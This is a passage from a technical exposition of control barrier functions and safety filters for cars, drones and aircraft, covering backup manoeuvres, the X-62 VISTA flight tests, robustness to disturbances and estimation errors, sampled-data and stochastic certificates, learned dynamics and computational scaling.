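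A computer can check the simulated trajectory only at separate times, so it might miss a brief violation between them. *Safe Input Regulation for Robotic Systems* (Singletary, 2022) derives a margin that rules this out. If the computer checks the car's distance every 0.1 seconds and the speed is at most 20 metres per second, every moment is within 0.05 seconds of a check. The distance can change by at most 1 metre in that time, so a margin of 1 metre is enough.

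### Why the set can be much smaller than the kernel

The kernel contains every state from which some inputs can keep the system safe, while the implicit safe set contains only those from which one particular manoeuvre brings it to safety in time. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) describes the implicit safe set as an under-approximation of the largest controlled invariant set. If the car's backup controller used at most half the available braking, the car would need about 81 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, twice the distance the kernel requires.

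A short horizon also excludes states. At 25 metres per second the car needs 4 seconds to slow to 5 metres per second, so with T = 3 it fails the test even a kilometre from the wall. Lengthening the horizon can only add states, as Chen and colleagues show, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions of longer manoeuvres may be less accurate. A larger backup set allows a shorter horizon.

Chen and colleagues measured the loss in a lane-keeping problem, where a car had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre and within 60 degrees of its direction. With a gentle backup controller that steered back to the centre at a set speed, the implicit safe set was clearly smaller than the set computed by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. When the controller instead slowed the car to a stop and steered more aggressively, the two sets were almost identical. Designers can also combine several manoeuvres,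 since a state is safe if at least one of them works from it. *SafeSpace* aggregates safe sets from backup controllers in this way.

### The blended safety filter

The function H can be used in the quadratic program from the previous section. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption on the backup set, the program has a solution at every state in the implicit safe set, because the backup controller's command satisfies the program's conditions. But the program needs gradients that describe how each later point of the simulated manoeuvre would shift if the present state changed slightly. Computing them for a drone model with 13 state variables means solving 169 differential equations in addition to the original 13. The program also needs a condition for each sampled time along the manoeuvre.

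Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, avoid both the gradients and the program by mixing the two commands directly. If the pilot asks for p(x, t) and the backup controller for k(x), the blended safety filter applies

u = (1 − λ)p(x, t) + λk(x), with λ = e^(−β max(0, H(x))).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 0 deep inside the safe set, where the pilot flies normally, and equals 1 on the boundary, where the backup controller has full control. The constant β sets how quickly control passes from one to the other. (The 2022 paper uses λ for the pilot's share. The convention here is the one from the later aircraft tests.)

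In the car example, H can be the distance from the wall at which the backup controller would bring the car to rest. Suppose β is 0.1 per metre and the driver holds full throttle at 20 metres per second. At 62.5 metres from the wall, H is 20 and λ is about 0.14, so the car still accelerates at 1.9 metres per second squared. At 47.5 metres and the same speed, H is 5 and λ is about 0.61, so the car brakes at 1.9 metres per second squared. At 42.5 metres, H is zero and the car brakes at the full 5.

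Blending is safe if λ equals 1 wherever H is zero and the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz. To leave the set, the state must first reach the boundary. There the blended command equals the backup command, so the state has the same velocity as it would under the backup controller. This velocity satisfies Nagumo's condition because the backup controller keeps the set invariant. The Lipschitz assumption excludes the exceptional cases in which that condition is not enough. The result holds even if the pilot is not trying to stay safe. The blended command also respects the actuator limits if both original commands do and the permitted range has no gaps.

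The filter does not need the gradient of H to find an acceptable input at the boundary, because it can use the backup command. Simulating the backup manoeuvre once gives the value of H that sets the weight. The disadvantage is that the filter weakens all of the pilot's commands near the boundary, including harmless ones. Singletary, Swann and colleagues acknowledge that a gradient-based filter allows faster motion along the boundary. They also found that the backup controller should move the drone away from the boundary, because a controller that only stopped it there would leave the pilot stuck with no authority.

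In tests on a racing drone, a 10-gram microcontroller ran the filter 400 times a second. In one flight, the pilot flew toward a virtual fence at 104 kilometres per hour, and the drone stopped 1.7 metres short of it. In another, the pilot sent no commands while the drone fell from 70 metres, and the filter stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground.

### A model and a backup turn for the F-16

An aeroplane is harder to protect because it cannot stop in mid-air. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested barrier-function filters in simulations of the X-62 VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. The paper concluded that suitable backup controllers and backup sets for aircraft still needed significant research. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe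 flight tests of a blended filter, called Guardrails, on the VISTA itself. As far as they know, nobody had previously flown a controller based on control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Their model has eight state variables: roll, pitch and yaw angles, north and east position, altitude, roll rate and load factor. The two inputs are the commanded roll rate and load factor, and the actual values follow the commands with a simple lag. The model treats the aircraft as a point mass, sets its angle of attack and sideslip to zero, and ignores wind. It has no equation for airspeed, which Guardrails did not control.

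The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, in whichever direction is shorter. It takes the aircraft away from a geofence, a virtual wall around forbidden airspace. The backup set contains the states in which the aircraft has completed the turn. This makes sense for a single straight fence, because the aircraft can then fly away indefinitely. The aircraft would eventually meet another fence inside a closed area, so a circling manoeuvre would be more suitable there.

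In a level turn at bank angle θ, the load factor is 1/cos θ and the turn radius is V²/(g tan θ), where V is the airspeed and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second, a 60-degree bank gives a load factor of 2 and a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, and half a circle takes about 37 seconds. At 75 degrees, the load factor is 3.9 and half a circle takes about 17 seconds. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues do not report the horizon they used, but the simulation has to reach the end of the turn, so the horizon is probably much longer than the few seconds that Singletary calls typical. A longer horizon makes the prediction more dependent on the model.

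### The flight tests

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the team ran fourteen test scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot flew the aircraft each time and tried to break the limits.

In the load-factor test, the limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the pilot pulled back hard on the stick to demand more. Guardrails enforced these limits by clamping the command, without computing an invariant set. This is enough in the model, where the load factor approaches its commanded value without overshooting, but the real aircraft overshot by fractions of a g. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the actuators being more complex than the simple lag in their model, and suggest adding a margin to the command or modelling the actuators in more detail.

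The team set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against the ceiling and then the floor, and the aircraft stayed between them. The weight λ stayed below 1 throughout, so the pilot never lost all authority, and the weight fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit. However, while the pilot pushed against a limit, the aircraft bobbed gently as control shifted back and forth.

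In the geofence test, the aircraft flew straight at the fence until Guardrails banked it onto a parallel course. The pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the fence for about 25 seconds. The weight stayed close to 1, and the aircraft held its course.

Other tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot aimed to reach the fence and the altitude floor at about the same time, and Guardrails rolled the aircraft to about 60 degrees while pulling its nose up. In another, which added load-factor limits, the pilot flew at the fence, turned away, then flew at it again while descending to the floor. Another scenario lasted ten minutes and included repeated attempts to breach the limits. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the altitude floor in these tests, although the load factor again slightly exceeded its limits. The paper does not report how close the aircraft came to the fence or the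 altitude limits.

These results are good evidence that a blended filter can enforce position limits on a full-size aircraft against hostile commands, even with a simplified model. They apply only to commands that pass through the filter. The pilot could also disengage Guardrails, and did so at the end of one test.

The developers say that Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, which restricted the pilot more than necessary. A filter that took control away more decisively near the limit would reduce the bobbing, but the team had deliberately left the pilot some authority there. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* is a first step towards reducing the bobbing without giving up that authority. The developers also say that the entry into the geofence turn could be more gradual.

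The aircraft also lost speed rapidly in some tests. The team thinks a limit on angle of attack or pitch might have prevented this, but Guardrails had neither. A filter can enforce only the limits it has been given, so Guardrails kept the aircraft at a permitted altitude and position but could still let another dangerous condition develop.

The tests did not cover faulty sensors or damage to the aircraft. If the altimeter read 500 feet too high, Guardrails could let the aircraft descend to 500 feet below the floor. If damage prevented the aircraft from turning as tightly as the model predicts, an escape that succeeded in simulation might fail in flight. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the method to uncertain dynamics.

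### Blending and switching

Many aircraft safety systems leave the pilot in full control until a collision is imminent, then switch entirely to a recovery manoeuvre rather than blending commands. The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last instant, though the pilot can override it. The company credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

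Hobbs and colleagues describe one of these cases, in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over at about 9,000 feet and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy is also set to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

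Switching can use the same implicit safe set as blending and give the same guarantee in the model, if the backup controller takes over before the state leaves the set. In practice, the two methods differ in how the aircraft behaves near the boundary. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish latched systems, which keep control until some release condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return it as soon as the state is safe again. A latched system interrupts whatever the pilot was doing, while an unlatched one may switch back and forth rapidly if the pilot keeps pushing towards the limit.

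Blending makes the transition gradual and lets a pilot fly along a limit for a long time, as the VISTA tests showed. But it starts changing commands before a recovery is necessary. This would be a nuisance in a ground-collision avoidance system, because fighter pilots sometimes have good reason to fly close to the ground. According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force requires Auto GCAS to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision.

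## What the guarantee assumes about the dynamics

The invariance proof for a control barrier function requires the real system to satisfy dh/dt ≥ −αh at every moment. A safety filter calculates dh/dt from a model, an estimate of the state and the input it is about to command, so the proof applies to the real system only if five assumptions hold.

The table shows what happens when each premise fails on its own. The car is 45 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second. According to the model it needs 40 metres to stop, so the filter treats it as safe. In each row it brakes as hard and as early as it can.

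| Premise | Example of a failure | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| The functions f and g are correct | The brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 6.3 m/s |
| Disturbances stay within the assumed bounds | The road slopes down at 5 degrees and the model assumes it is flat | 5.2 m/s |
| The state estimate is accurate | The speedometer reads 20 m/s when the speed is 22 | 5.8 m/s |
| The actuators carry out commands as given | The brakes respond half a second late, which uses up 10 metres | 7.1 m/s |
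| The filter updates fast enough | A least-restrictive filter updates every half second, and the driver holds the speed until the next update | 7.1 m/s |

In all five cases the true rate of change of h is lower than the calculated one, or falls below it before the next update. If the gap is at most E, the real system satisfies only dh/dt ≥ −αh − E. A designer can add E to the filter's requirement, or accept that h may fall below zero and calculate how far. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) describes these as two distinct philosophies. The second is usually less restrictive but tends to allow small violations.

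### Planning for the worst disturbance

A robust control barrier function takes the first approach. Let the dynamics be dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u + p(x)w, where the disturbance w can take any value in a known set W. At every state in the safe set, some admissible input must satisfy

∇h · (f + gu) + min over w in W of (∇h · p w) ≥ −α(h).

Because w is unknown, the same input has to work for every w in W. The expression is linear in w, so if W is a polygon or its higher-dimensional equivalent, the minimum is at one of the corners. *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation* (2021) uses this to test only a finite list of extreme points instead of all of W.

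For the car, take the earlier disturbance of up to 1 metre per second squared, which covers either the weak brakes or the slope in the table, but not both at once. The old function h = d − v²/10 no longer works, because on its boundary the car would have to brake at 6 metres per second squared. The function h = d − v²/8, which describes the robust viability kernel, does work, and the filter's cap becomes

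u ≤ −5 + 4αh/v.

With α = 0.5, if a driver tries to hold 20 metres per second, the filter now starts braking 100 metres from the wall instead of 80. It brakes this early on every trip, even on flat roads with perfect brakes.

Freire and colleagues consider the shortage of construction methods one of the main drawbacks of robust barrier functions. Their method starts from a controller that stabilises the system, and measures how far the resulting motion stays from the limits despite disturbances. In *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach to backup manoeuvres, surrounding the predicted path with a tube that widens over time and requiring the whole tube to be safe. For the car, an uncertainty of 1 metre per second squared shifts the predicted position by up to t²/2 metres, or 8 metres after four seconds, so long manoeuvres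 are affected most. The F-16 model in the previous section did not include wind, and a steady wind of 10 metres per second would carry an aircraft 370 metres off course during a 37-second turn.

A designer can recover some of the lost space by estimating the disturbance during operation. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (Das, Wei and Burdick, 2023) combines a disturbance estimator with a bound on its error, and tests the combination in simulations of cruise control and a multirotor drone. If an estimator established that the brakes fall short by at most 0.5 metres per second squared, the car would need about 44 metres to stop instead of 50. But the estimate is based on what the machine has done so far, and data from gentle braking may be of little use in predicting how the brakes behave at full force.

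### Letting the safe set grow with the disturbance

The robust condition promises nothing if w leaves W. Input-to-state safety instead gives a guarantee that weakens gradually as the disturbance grows. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, show why an ordinary barrier condition does not already provide this. Their system is

dx/dt = −x + x²u, with the limit x ≤ 2.

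The controller u = 0 is safe because x then decays towards zero from any positive value. If the actuator adds a constant error of 1, the rate at x = 2 is −2 + 4 = 2, so the state leaves the safe set and goes to infinity in about 0.7 seconds.

The remedy is to ask for more wherever the input has a strong effect on h, since input errors also have a strong effect there. Let a = gᵀ∇h, as in the safety filter, and let δ be the largest input error. The filter requires

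dh/dt ≥ −αh + ‖a‖²/ε,

where ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. The error can reduce dh/dt by at most ‖a‖δ. Since ‖a‖²/ε − ‖a‖δ is never less than −εδ²/4, the real system satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh − εδ²/4, and a state that starts in the safe set always has

h ≥ −εδ²/(4α).

In the example, the controller u = −x² satisfies the stronger condition with α = ε = 1 and guarantees x ≤ 2.25 when δ = 1. The filter can run without a value for δ, but calculating the size of the guaranteed set requires one. The derivation also assumes that the actuators can supply the control that the extra term requires, both inside the original set and just outside it. The car's kernel function does not meet this assumption, because once h is negative even full braking cannot raise it.

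Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, found that a real heavy truck needed such a correction. The truck, driving without a trailer, had to keep a safe distance behind a vehicle that braked hard from 16 metres per second. The team fed its controller the same recording of the lead vehicle each time so that the runs were comparable. An ordinary CBF filter kept the required distance in simulation but repeatedly failed to on the truck. The filter's model assumed that the truck would accelerate or brake exactly as commanded, but the real response lagged, and commanded and actual acceleration differed by up to about 4 metres per second squared.

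The team then added the correction, assumed δ = 4.5, and ran each setting three times. In the table, h is the distance to the lead vehicle minus the required distance. The last column gives the increase in the steady following distance, which should have been 25 metres.

| Setting of ε | Guaranteed lower bound on h | Lowest h in the tests | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.8 | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
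| Constant, 4 | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| Smaller as h falls | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |

With a constant ε of 4 the truck performed well, but the guarantee is worthless because it permits a shortfall of 200 metres on a 25-metre gap. Lowering ε to 0.8 improves the guarantee somewhat but doubles the following distance. Making ε depend on h concentrates the correction near the boundary, which gives a far better guarantee for the same following distance. Even then, the theorem permits a shortfall of 4.4 metres, although the truck kept its full distance in three experimental runs against one recorded stop.

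### Errors in the state estimate

A filter can have a perfect model and still apply it to the wrong state. Suppose the car is 38 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, but its speedometer reads 19. The filter calculates a stopping distance of 36.1 metres, which leaves a margin of 1.9 metres, although the car can no longer stop before the wall.

If the estimate x̂ is always within a distance e of the true state, one repair is to shrink the set. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, require h(x̂) to be at least l times e, where l is the steepest slope of h. At speeds up to 20 metres per second, l is about 4.1 for the car's kernel function, so if e is 1, h(x̂) must be at least 4.1 metres. This margin would have covered the faulty speedometer's error. The argument assumes that the estimate follows the model's equations, which is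 often untrue when it jumps with each new sensor reading.

Measurement-robust CBFs drop that assumption. They require

∇h(x̂) · (f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − e(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

The constant L₁ bounds how quickly ∇h · f + α(h) changes with the state, and L₂ does the same for ∇h · g. The subtracted term is the most that the barrier condition can differ between x̂ and the true state, so the true state satisfies the ordinary condition. For the car with e = 1 and α = 0.5, even full braking meets this requirement only if the apparent margin h(x̂) is at least about 8 metres, twice what the simpler method needs.

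The term L₂‖u‖ also means that a larger input increases the possible error. Where the input has little effect on h, increasing it can make the condition harder to satisfy, and there may be no input that satisfies it. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that some systems with a CBF therefore have no measurement-robust CBF.

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* tests the method on a Segway, a two-wheeled inverted pendulum. The Segway had to stay within 2 metres of its starting point while a driver sent it forwards at 1 metre per second. It estimated its position from camera images, and the team set e to 0.4 metres from motion-capture data. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the measurement-robust filter, both stayed within the limit. The proof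 requires true upper bounds on the slopes of the barrier functions, and the team used the largest slopes it found by sampling states in simulation. The largest value in a sample can be lower than the true maximum, so the Segway's guarantee depends partly on that sampling.

Nanayakkara and colleagues avoid putting e into the filter at all. They require

dh/dt ≥ −αh + γ₁‖a‖ + γ₂‖a‖²,

calculated at the estimated state. The γ₂ term is the correction from input-to-state safety. The γ₁ term keeps the original set invariant as long as the error is small enough, and for somewhat larger errors an enlarged set is invariant instead. If the inputs have no limits, every CBF can be used in this way.

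In one simulation, a wheeled robot drove along a corridor that extended 1 unit to either side of its centre line. The nominal controller was designed to track a path that swung out to 2 units. An artificial error made the robot appear deeper inside the safe set than it was, with each of the four state variables off by up to δ. Over ten seconds, the ordinary filter violated the safety condition with δ as low as 0.1, and adding the γ₂ term alone reduced the violations but didn't prevent them. With both the γ₁ and γ₂ terms large enough, the robot stayed safe even at δ = 0.25. However, these terms could also make the controller too cautious. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and an actual error of only 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and hardly followed its path. Raising the two constants doesn't give unlimited protection either, since large values make the controller react too strongly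 to small changes in the estimate, which lowers the error it can tolerate.

### Delays and slow updates

If the brakes respond T seconds late, a command issued now will act on the state that the car reaches T seconds from now. The usual fix is to predict that state, taking into account the commands already sent, and apply the filter to it. If the delay is half a second and no braking is under way, a car at 45 metres and 20 metres per second will be at 35 metres when the command takes effect, so h at the predicted state is −5. At this speed, the filter has to command full braking at 50 metres. The prediction depends on the same model as the rest of the filter, and if the delay varies, the filter has to allow for the longest delay.

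Slow updates cause a related problem, because the state moves on while the filter holds its command. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, give several corrections for this. In the least restrictive of those that they compare analytically, T is the time between updates and η is the fastest rate at which dh/dt itself can fall. At each update the filter requires

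dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + ηT/2, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

After τ seconds, h has changed by at least τ(dh/dt) − ητ²/2, and the condition ensures that this change never takes h below zero before the next update.

In the earlier example of a car 40.5 metres from the wall, with an update every tenth of a second, the uncorrected filter braked too gently to prevent a crash. The car's η is 4.8, reached at full throttle, and with γ = 1 the corrected condition requires braking at 3.8 metres per second squared. This is slightly more than the 3.7 an exact calculation gives, but the correction keeps the condition linear in u, so the filter is still a quadratic program.

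The correction makes a strip along the boundary unusable, because where h is below ηT²/(2γ), the condition requires h to rise and braking cannot make it rise. With γ = 1, the strip is 2.4 centimetres wide for updates every tenth of a second and 2.4 metres wide for updates every second. Breeden and colleagues prove that their correction is at most half as large as one based on Lipschitz constants and the state's maximum speed.

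*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses the predicted value of h at the next update instead of the derivative of h, and adds a margin proportional to T. This approach removes the need to know the relative degree. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) keeps the filter unchanged and proves that a slightly enlarged set is invariant when the errors from holding the input are small enough. A computer cannot run a backup controller continuously either, so *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines the implicit safe set for backup methods by simulating a backup controller that changes its output only at the update times.

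### Random disturbances

All these repairs assume that errors are bounded. Engineers often model sensor noise, gusts and similar effects with a normal distribution, which allows errors of any size. If every step carries some minimum chance of a jump out of the safe set, the system will eventually leave it. A certificate for such a system has to bound the probability that it leaves within a given time.

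The certificate is again a function B of the state, nonnegative everywhere and at least 1 on the unsafe states. Instead of never increasing, B must not increase on average:

E[B(next state) | present state] ≤ B(present state).

A quantity with this property is called a supermartingale. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then gives

P(the system ever reaches an unsafe state) ≤ B(x₀),

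where x₀ is the starting state. To see why, stop the process as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. The average of B is then still at most B(x₀). But B is at least 1 in every run that has reached an unsafe state and at least 0 in the others, so the fraction of unsafe runs cannot exceed B(x₀). For example, suppose that at each step a quantity grows by half or shrinks by half with equal probability. It starts at 1 and must stay below 100. Its average does not change, so B = x/100 is a supermartingale, and the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%.

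That example works because the random changes become small when x is small. With noise that never fades, B usually has to be allowed to rise by some amount c per step on average. The bound then covers only a limited number of steps T:

P(the system reaches an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT.

The proof is the same, applied to B plus c for each step that remains.

Suppose a system moves from x to 0.9x + w at each step, where w is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. It starts at x = 1, and states with |x| ≥ 10 are unsafe. Let B = x²/100. The average of B after one step is 0.81B + 0.0001, so B increases by at most c = 0.0001 per step on average. Since B(x₀) = 0.01, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 1,000 steps is at most 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.11.

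If the noise is normal, the true probability is negligible, since x soon settles to within a few tenths of zero. The bound is much higher because it uses only the variance of the noise and ignores most of the pull towards zero. It also grows with time. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes, and after 16.5 minutes the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits the probability. Doubling the variance would raise the 1,000-step bound to 0.21, so an engineer who misjudges the variance gets the wrong bound.

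In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) apply a barrier condition directly to the probability that the system stays safe for a given number of future steps under its nominal controller. Their filter permits only inputs for which the expected value of this probability does not fall too fast towards a chosen threshold, such as 95%. They prove that the expected value then stays above the threshold. They test the method on a simulated car, described by 12 state variables, that must keep its lane on a road with unknown friction. An estimator updates a probability distribution for the friction as the car drives. A language model translates the driver's instructions into the safe set and the estimator's settings.

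The calculated value of Ψ depends on that distribution. Suppose the estimator gives a 90% chance to a dry road, where the car is certain to stay in its lane, and a 10% chance to ice, where the car has a 50% chance of sliding off. The calculated chance of staying safe is 95%, which meets the threshold, but the chance is only 50% if the road is icy.

### Learned dynamics

When f and g are unknown, engineers can fit them to data. The barrier condition then requires a bound on the fitted model's error.

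One source of such bounds is the Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a function's value at a new point from measurements at other points. It gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and grows away from it. Under suitable assumptions, the error in the prediction is at most βσ(x) everywhere in a region, with a chosen probability such as 95%, for some constant β. If the method has learned f and the engineer knows g, the filter can require

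∇h · (μ + gu) − β‖∇h‖σ(x) ≥ −α(h).

This is a robust CBF with a disturbance set that shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose brake tests give a predicted deceleration of 4.8 metres per second squared with a standard deviation of 0.2, and β = 2. The filter then assumes a deceleration of at least 4.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 4.4, so the car needs about 45.5 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If more tests reduce the standard deviation to 0.05, it needs about 42.6 metres.

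The bound assumes that the engineer has chosen a suitable kernel, the formula that determines how closely the function's values at two points are related. It also assumes limits on the measurement noise and on how sharply the function can vary. These assumptions can fail without changing the standard deviation σ. If all the tests took place on dry roads and wetness is not an input to the model, σ is still 0.2 in the rain. If the wet brakes deliver only 3 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking 45.5 metres from the wall hits it at about 11 metres per second.

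Conformal prediction makes no assumption about smoothness. The engineer sets aside some data and measures the model's errors on them. With 99 errors, there is at least a 95% probability that the next one will be no larger than the 95th smallest. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means the new case is as likely as any of the old ones to have the largest error, the second largest, and so on. But the 95% applies to one prediction, and a filter that makes 1,000 predictions might exceed the bound 50 times. The engineer can instead record the largest error in each of 99 journeys, which gives a bound for an entire new journey. This takes far more data and usually produces a larger bound.

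Exchangeability becomes doubtful once the filter acts on the model. Data from human drivers who brake early, for example, contain few cases of a car 45 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second. A least-restrictive filter lets a driver reach such states, where the model may be much less accurate. With a suitable kernel, a Gaussian process reflects the greater uncertainty there because σ grows away from the data, but a basic conformal bound is a single number that stays the same in every state.

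A planner that uses the model to choose among actions makes this worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, reports that errors can accumulate over a predicted trajectory and that optimisation can favour actions with overoptimistic predictions. Suppose a planner compares 100 manoeuvres that would all leave no margin in reality, and the predicted margins have independent, normally distributed errors with zero mean and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The manoeuvre that looks safest will, on average, appear to leave about 2.5 metres. A model that is unbiased over all the manoeuvres can therefore still be badly wrong about the one the planner picks. The survey also warns that a learned state may lose information needed for safety, such as the position of an obstacle that has gone out of view, even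 if it keeps what the task requires.

Engineers can collect new data with the filter running and recalculate the bound. But the new bound changes the filter, which changes the states the machine visits, so they may have to repeat the process in small steps. For brakes, a test track can supply the missing cases, but it is disputed whether anyone could do the same for a model of the open world. Until the new data arrive, the safest course is to keep the machine close to states that the old data cover, which shrinks its operating envelope.

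## Why the number of state variables matters

The car has only two state variables, and a short calculation gives its viability kernel. Most machines have more. The drone model in the section on backup manoeuvres has 13, which makes it impractical to work out the kernel by hand. How quickly the difficulty grows with the number of variables depends on whether the task is to compute the kernel, find a certificate for a possibly much smaller set, or check an existing certificate.

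As Garg and colleagues describe, the hard part is finding a valid CBF for arbitrary dynamics. Using a known CBF while the machine runs usually takes little computation, because the filter only has to solve a small quadratic program at the present state. Even if h is a neural network with 13 inputs and two layers of 64 units, evaluating it takes only about 5,000 multiplications. Backup methods need more computation because they simulate a manoeuvre at every update.

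### Computing the kernel on a grid

A grid with 100 points per variable has 10⁴ cells for two variables and 10¹² for six. Storing a four-byte number in each cell takes 40 kilobytes for two variables and 4 terabytes for six. The drone would need 10²⁶ cells, and even a crude grid with ten points per variable would have 10¹³. This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality.

Solvers for the Hamilton-Jacobi equation have nevertheless become much faster. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes one that runs on a single workstation graphics processor. The paper's test problems with three and four variables are pursuit games in which one vehicle tries to avoid another.

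| State variables | Points per variable | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 132,651 | 9 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 1.0 million | 102 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 0.9 million | 16 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 220 ms |

Engineers used to compute such sets beforehand, typically in minutes to hours, and could not update them when the wind or the road changed. A robot can now recompute a three-variable set many times a second. It can handle four variables at that speed only on a coarse grid, and Weekly and Bayen say that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. They also advise treating a thin band along the computed boundary as uncertain, because rounding can change how states there are classified.

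If each cell took the same time to compute, a grid with 51 points for each of six variables would take about ten minutes and 70 gigabytes, more than three times the processor's memory. Eight variables would take 17 days and 183 terabytes. With more time and a larger computer, an engineer can therefore handle about six variables, but not many more.

### The size of a sum-of-squares search

A sum-of-squares search does not need a grid. As an earlier section explained, it looks for a matrix Q with one row for each monomial in a list. For a certificate of degree 8, the list contains every monomial of degree up to 4, which for n variables gives

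(n + 4)(n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/24 rows.

| State variables | Grid cells at 100 per variable | Side of Q | Distinct entries in Q | Coefficients to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 15 | 120 | 45 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 210 | 22,155 | 3,003 |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 10,626 | 56 million | 3.1 million |

For a fixed degree, the side of Q grows roughly as the fourth power of n, far slower than the size of a grid. A standard solver still can't handle twenty variables, because it sets up a system of linear equations with one equation per coefficient, and storing that system in full would take about 77 terabytes. The condition on dB/dt needs an even larger matrix than Q. If the dynamics are cubic, dB/dt has degree 10 and its matrix has a side of 53,130.

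The certificate's degree matters as much as the number of variables. A degree-2 certificate in twenty variables needs only a 21-by-21 matrix, but a certificate of such low degree may not exist.

Checking a given polynomial involves matrices of similar size, but it avoids the products of unknowns that make the search non-convex. Clark (2025) therefore treats checking and searching separately in *A Semialgebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*. The framework also covers actuator limits and dynamics with sines and cosines, and Clark applies it to a quadrotor and a power converter.

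### Working with fewer variables

Safety sometimes depends on fewer variables than the machine has. In the three-variable pursuit game, each of the two aircraft has a position in the plane and a heading, for a total of six variables, but only their relative position and relative heading affect whether they collide. With 51 grid points per variable, this symmetry reduces the grid from about 18 billion cells to 132,651 without any loss of accuracy.

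Decomposition splits a system into parts. Two cars that each face their own wall have four state variables between them, but a joint state is viable exactly when each car can stop in time. Two grids of 10⁴ cells therefore replace one of 10⁸. If the parts affect each other, the designer can treat the interaction as a disturbance. Suppose a tow rope joins the cars and changes the acceleration of each by at most 1 metre per second squared. Each car is then safe if it satisfies the earlier robust condition, d ≥ v²/8. The combined set is smaller than the true kernel because the designer has assumed that the rope always pulls each car in its worst direction.

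A reduced-order model leaves out variables that a lower-level controller can manage. For example, a designer can plan a drone's movements as if it were a point that moves at any commanded velocity, and leave its tilt and rotation to the flight controller. Cohen and colleagues show how to combine a CBF for the simple model with a Lyapunov function that proves the full system tracks the simple model.

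The car illustrates the idea. In the simple model the controller chooses the speed directly, and the rule v = αd keeps the car from reaching the wall. The real car has some speed error e = v − αd, which its speed controller reduces at a rate λ, so that de/dt = −λe. The distance then changes at the rate −αd − e. If λ is greater than α, the function

h = d − e/(λ − α)

satisfies dh/dt = −αh, so it never becomes negative if it starts nonnegative. When the car is going too fast, the tracking error therefore uses up e/(λ − α) metres of room. Take α = 0.1 and λ = 1.1. At 150 metres the car should be doing 15 metres per second, and if it is doing 16, the error costs 1 metre. Correcting it requires braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, which is within the car's limit. If the speed controller is slower than the rule it has to follow, with λ below α, the argument fails.

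Cohen and colleagues review uses of this approach on drones, legged robots, robot arms and heavy trucks. The proof for the full machine depends on the claim about tracking, which can be hard to prove for a walking robot. If engineers have only measured the tracking error in tests, the guarantee is only as reliable as those tests.

### Learned value functions

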